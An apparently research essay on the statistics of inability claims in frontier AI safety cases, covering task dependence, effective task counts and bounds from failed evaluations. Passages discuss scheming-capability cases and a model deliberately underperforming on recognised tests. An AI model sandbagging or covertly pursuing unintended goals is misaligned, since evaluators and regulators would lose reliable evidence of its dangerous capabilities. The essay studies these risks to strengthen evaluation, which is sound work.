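Inability claims usually appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. The safety case template for cyberattacks by Goemans and colleagues starts from a way the system could cause harm, such as helping someone without hacking experience find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. It then uses two suites of capture-the-flag exercises as a proxy for that harm. In these exercises, the model has to find a string hidden in a target computer system. If the model scores no higher than a novice security professional would, the developer concludes that it cannot provide the dangerous help.

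Task dependence affects the inference from test scores to harm. Goemans and colleagues consider the tasks adequate if a low score on either suite implies that the risk is of no concern. If a model fails every task in a suite at the same obstacle, the suite doesn't meet that condition unless an attacker would face the obstacle too. Their template includes the related concern that combined scores may miss the full breadth of real-world ability because of interaction effects, and it suggests outside validation or a task standard as a remedy. But it doesn't include an estimate of how many independent tasks the suites are equivalent to. A developer could add this as a separate claim, for example that a suite is equivalent to at least ten independent tasks for the target model, and give the estimate and the population of models it is based on as evidence, so that reviewers could challenge the claim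 directly.

### Confidence in a safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied a general method called Assurance 2.0 to this template. One of its formulas gives the factor by which a second piece of evidence, E₂, raises the probability of a claim C after a first piece, E₁:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

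They use it to compare two ways of detecting new attacks, but it also applies to failed tasks. Suppose C is the claim that a model lacks a capability, evaluators initially give C a 50% probability, and a model with the capability would pass half the tasks. One failure raises the probability of C to 67%. If the results of the first two tasks are independent for a model with the capability, the overall chance of a second failure is 83%. A model without the capability is certain to fail, so the ratio is 1/0.83, or 1.2, and a second failure raises the probability of C to 80%. If the second task always has the same result as the first, a second failure is certain whether or not C is true, and the probability stays at 67%, even after another 58 such failures.

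Assuming independence overstates the evidence from a set of failures, but it understates confidence in a safety case that needs several claims to be true together. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a safety case fragment with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each, assuming the components were independent. If all seven could only be wrong together, 95% confidence in each would be enough.

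They also estimated how likely each doubt about the template was to hold up. They asked 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing an assigned expert role, and repeated the exercise ten times. The estimates for the doubt about combined scores averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of 5 points across the ten runs. This small spread shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that it is accurate. Fifty copies of one model are likely to share many errors, so they provide far less information than fifty independent experts would.

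### Inability claims in recent reports

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro claims that the model is unable to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. It argues that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation to do so, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people over three months. The reviewers concluded that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. The results moderately supported the claim that the model was not robustly stealthy on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth needed in deployment.

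The reviewers did not publish numerical estimates of how strong this evidence was, partly because the tests overlapped. An effective task count would help with the overlap, but not with what they considered the main disputes, which were whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results applied to deployment.

DeepMind also assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular tests will stay below the corresponding capability level. The reviewers objected that the safety case relies on models lacking some abilities that developers are actively trying to improve, because those abilities also make a product more useful. An estimate of task dependence would have to remain accurate after the same improvements.

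Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

According to *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the model's system card by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be about as capable as its Mythos model, so it concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed any threshold that Mythos had not. Thezvi complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are saturated, which leaves the company relying on impressions.

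This comparison assumes that an inability transfers between models of similar overall capability, but such models can fail different tasks. Opus 5 has an estimated score of 162.1 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index, close to the 161 for Claude Fable 5, another recent Anthropic model. Yet the same commentary describes Opus 5 as slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology and worse at chaining software exploits, partly because Anthropic avoided training it on cyber tasks.

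*Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic applied lighter safety rules to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it considered them unable to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. The company no longer makes this inability claim about its newer models and has tightened their rules. Estimates of task dependence from the older models would predate that change.

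It is hard to tell from OpenAI's recent reports how much evidence a collection of tests provides. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, including two on troubleshooting. These evaluations could share obstacles, but their titles are not enough to tell. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If results from the same academic share a topic or method, it could provide as few as seven independent results. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, so it would be a weak basis for an inability claim even if all 21 results were independent.

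None of the nine public disclosures that Kaur reviewed reported task dependence, so readers cannot calculate an effective task count or judge whether it transfers to the target.

### How much the bound can change

Suppose a frontier model passes none of the 60 tasks a developer tests it on. The developer estimates an effective task count from current models and puts it into the zero-pass formula. The table shows this calculation for the earlier simplified example, in which each task has one shared requirement and also requires one skill of its own.

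| What becomes more common as models improve | Count from current models | Bound on success rate | Count for stronger models | Bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific skills | 36 | 8% | 1.5 | 86% |
| The shared skill | 2.1 | 76% | 9.4 | 27% |

If specific skills have become more common, the developer reports that the model succeeds at most 8% of the time, when the effective count for stronger models supports only an upper bound of 86%. Both bounds use the same 60 failures and the arithmetic is correct, but the developer has taken the correlation from the wrong models. The bounds are rough because they treat the effective count as a number of independent trials.

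If the shared skill has become more common, the old count makes the evidence look weaker than the new one does, so using the old count seems cautious. The bound falls from 76% to 27% with the new count, but weaker correlations also make each failure less informative about tasks outside the suite. The pass rate in this example also rises from 5% to 45%, so the developer has less reason to expect an inability in the first place.

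As in the earlier example of ten failures in a row, one of these stronger models that fails all 60 tasks almost certainly lacks the shared skill, so its failures would have one cause rather than nine.

For this reason, even the bound of 27% can be too low. Suppose an obstacle blocks a model completely on one in ten families of tasks, and the model passes half the tasks in the other families. Its overall success rate is 45%, and the correlation within families is 0.09, the same value that gave the count of 9.4. If all 60 tasks come from one family, the model has a 10% chance of failing every one. The 27% bound would then be below the model's true success rate 10% of the time, whereas a 95% bound should be too low at most 5% of the time.

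The choice of what to count can affect a result even before anyone estimates a correlation. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an AI evaluation procedure for false positives and found none among 20 components, so the upper bound on the false-positive rate was 13.9%. Dividing the same results into 54 finer units lowers the bound to 5.4%. Both bounds were below the 20% tolerance set in advance. With a 10% tolerance, the procedure would have passed if counted by finer units and failed if counted by components. Developers should therefore choose the unit before they see any results.

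### Reporting a range of correlations

One remedy is to calculate the bound for a range of correlations instead of a single estimate. Kaur's reporting template allows an upper limit on the correlation in place of an estimate, which is useful here because the correlation can't be estimated from a model that passes no tasks. The table shows the 95% bound after 60 failures under three assumptions about how tasks depend on one another.

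| Correlation | Design-effect count | Bound from the count | Beta-binomial bound | Bound with an all-or-nothing obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 | 18% | 11% | 49% |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 29% | 15% | 66% |
| 0.20 | 4.7 | 47% | 25% | 79% |
| 0.40 | 2.4 | 71% | 45% | 88% |

The last column assumes that an obstacle blocks some families of tasks completely and that the model has the same success rate in all the others. With 60 tasks from one family, a complete failure almost always means that the family is a blocked one. The bound is therefore the overall success rate p at which 5% of families are blocked. Combining this with the formula for the correlation gives

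p / (1 − p) = 19ρ

If a developer reports results for correlations from 0.05 to 0.40, the usual calculation gives bounds from 18% to 71%. Readers can then see how much the claim depends on the correlation. But a range of correlations taken from current models may not include the right value for a stronger model. In the simplified example, the correlation rises from 0.01 to 0.66 as specific skills spread. The range also leaves out uncertainty about the kind of dependence. At a correlation of 0.05, changing the assumed kind of dependence moves the bound from 11% to 49%, a larger change than doubling the correlation produces in any column.

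### Estimates from the strongest models

Evaluators could also estimate dependence from only the strongest available models, which probably fail for reasons most like the target model's. This avoids the effects of pooling them with much weaker models.

Six models are too few to estimate the correlation between two tasks precisely. The usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.2 would run from about −0.73 to 0.87, and averaging over many pairs of tasks helps only a little. The correlation is also undefined for any task that none of the six models passes.

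A compromise is to start with an estimate from a larger population of models and adjust it towards the strongest models' results. With six models, the adjustment would have to be small, so the estimate would still depend mainly on weaker models. The developer should report how much the estimate changes when it is calculated from only the strongest models.

### Partial scores from the target model

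A target that passes no tasks may still complete some steps within them. Goemans and colleagues suggest exercises such as finding the file that contains a vulnerability and then the vulnerable code within it. Scoring these steps separately makes the target's own results vary, so evaluators no longer have to rely entirely on other models.

Two models could both fail every task in a set of 60 five-step tasks. One always completes the first step and fails at the second, while the other fails at different steps on different tasks. The first model may face a single obstacle, but the second probably has several reasons for failing. Their pass/fail results are identical, but evaluators can use the partial scores to decide where to look for shared causes.

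However, partial scores help only when a model completes some steps, and a model that fails every first step still scores zero on every task. Steps within a task are also dependent by design, because a model usually has to finish one before it can attempt the next. Three hundred steps therefore provide much less evidence than three hundred separate tasks. Even a model that always stops at the same step could be failing there for 60 different reasons.

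*The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), a paper on clustered data, explains that the same data can have different effective sample sizes at different cutoffs. The correlation between numerical scores can't be used in place of the correlation between results above and below a cutoff. An effective sample size calculated for completing half a task may therefore be wrong for completing all of it. The paper recommends repeating the calculation for each cutoff and reporting an uncertainty interval and the number of clusters. The calculation can't be done for full completion if no model has completed a task.

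When a model fails at one step of a task, evaluators can learn about the later steps by giving it the answer and letting it continue. If it then finishes the task, the missing step was its main obstacle, while another failure is evidence of a further weakness. The result applies to a model with help, but this may be the relevant case if an attacker could provide the same help.

### Reading transcripts, fixing faults and retesting

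Transcripts often reveal whether a model lacked a skill or had a broken tool, which correlations cannot do. Evaluators can read what the model did, identify a shared cause of failure, fix it and run the tasks again. If the model now passes some tasks, the original failures were poor evidence of inability. If it still fails, that fault cannot be the sole explanation.

Goemans and colleagues set a similar standard for eliciting a model's abilities. They recommend improving prompts, tools and training until evaluators see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. To apply this standard to dependence, a developer would report the main causes of failure and how many tasks each affected. An effective task count measured before the repairs might no longer apply, so evaluators would also need to rerun as much of the model population as is still available in the repaired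 harness.

Kaur suggests that evaluators could also test a reference model known to have the capability and measure how often the procedure detects it. If the reference model also fails all 60 tasks, the target's failures are weak evidence that it lacks the capability. If the reference model passes many, a fault that affects every model is unlikely. For a capability that no model yet has, there may be no suitable reference model. Even when there is one, its success does not rule out a refusal that occurs only in the target.

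Outside evaluators may not have access to the parts of a transcript that matter most, because developers of closed models do not consistently provide reasoning traces. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, hiding models' reasoning raised the squared error of ability estimates in cybersecurity from 0.20 to 0.75, and removing tool interactions raised it to 0.79. The study used transcripts to predict ability, not to find causes of failure, but explaining a failed attack would probably require the same information.

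Deliberate underperformance is harder to fix than a broken tool. A model that recognises a test could follow a single policy of failing every task. Kaur argues that adding tasks would then provide little further evidence, because all the results depend on that policy. Goemans and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on successful examples to bring out hidden abilities. They acknowledge that this can fail if the examples are poor or the training does not generalise.

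### More varied tasks

Developers can also reduce dependence when they build the suite by varying the tools, starting points and graders across tasks, so that no single obstacle affects them all.

In the earlier example, an obstacle blocked a model completely on three in eight task families, so the model had a 37.5% chance of failing all 60 tasks if they came from one family. That chance falls to 14% with two families of 30 tasks and to 2% with four families of 15. Spreading the same number of tasks across more families makes a complete failure much stronger evidence of inability.

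This calculation assumes that a model blocked on one family is no more likely to be blocked on another. But refusals and deliberate underperformance could affect all four families, and Sha and Zhao's comparison of software libraries showed that different subject matter doesn't guarantee independence. Developers could choose tasks that appear independent among current models, but they would then have to assume that the independence holds for more capable ones.

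A varied suite should also cover different ways of causing the harm in question. A developer could make a suite more diverse by adding tasks that an attacker would never need, but failures on those tasks would be weak evidence about the danger. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, so an outside expert should preferably check the selection.

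### Limiting the claim to a range of models

A developer can state how far a dependence estimate is meant to apply and when it needs recalculating. Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketch a safety case with such limits in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). It allows for the improvement expected from a year of better prompts and supporting software, and for the improvement expected from additional training that uses more than 10% of the original pre-training compute. Once a system has improved beyond these allowances, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

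The developer could limit its task-dependence estimate to models within a certain distance, on a capability index, of the strongest model in the population. The limit should also cover the harness and the training method, because a new reasoning method could change which tasks a model tends to fail together even if its overall score rises only slightly. DeepMind's reviewers recommended that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For a dependence estimate, this could be a transcript that reveals a new common cause of failure, or a pass on a task that the estimate had treated as redundant with several failed tasks.

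Nobody yet knows how wide such a range should be. The direct test described earlier could help set it, but only for changes that resemble past ones. A developer might choose a wide range to avoid repeating the work.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how to justify the safety of advanced AI, considers inability arguments conservative only when the developer demonstrates a large margin of safety. Its example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, which is far weaker than today's models. The report rates inability arguments as weak in scalability because an AI system able to automate half of cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities. An error in the effective task count matters most when the margin is small, which is also when evaluators can learn least about the target from current models.

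### Whether the bound should guide decisions

The bounds from these calculations may be too loose to be useful. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Converting a bound of 27% or 86% on task success into a yearly risk requires estimates of attackers, attempts and defences. Even 60 fully independent failures would leave a bound of about 5%. Expert judgement about the rest of the argument may therefore matter far more than the effective task count.

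Many practitioners distrust this sort of number. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative confidence methods and one had a positive view. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold because a numerical one would suggest more rigour than current methods can provide. DeepMind's reviewers found it valuable to weigh the evidence formally, but the outputs were not directly useful.

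*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) raises a more basic objection. Passing a task proves that a system can do at least that much, but failures do not set a comparable upper limit on its abilities, because real tasks do not come from standardised test sets. Kaur makes the same point mathematically, showing that without an assumption linking the test to deployment, even a perfect test record places no bound on behaviour in deployment. A correct effective task count would not provide that link.

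These objections are good reasons not to treat the bound as the probability of a catastrophe. They are weaker reasons to leave out the count, because experts who rely on judgement also have to decide how much evidence 60 failures provide. Someone who finds 60 failures much more convincing than ten is assuming that the other 50 add new evidence. If the developer reports only the number of tasks, readers may treat all the tasks as independent, which is the assumption most favourable to the claim.

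*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers identify the idealisations in a safety case and show that they are "true enough" for the decision. This is a reasonable standard for both an effective task count and the assumption that it transfers, since both are idealisations.

Whether a count is accurate enough depends on the decision. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks that deploying an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify deployment, the evidence has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model would pass half the tasks and a safe one would pass none, seven independent failures are enough, since 2⁷ is 128. By this rough calculation, an effective count of 9.4 is enough, while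 counts of 2.1 and 1.5 shift the odds by factors of only about 4 and 3. If an unsafe model would pass only 5% of the tasks, the regulator needs 90 independent failures, which a suite of 60 cannot provide even if every task is independent.

A loose bound can still affect a decision. If the regulator would reach the same decision for every plausible count, a more precise estimate adds little. But if a count of nine would justify deployment and a count of two would not, the developer needs further evidence, such as tests on new task families or proof that safeguards would work even if the model had the capability.
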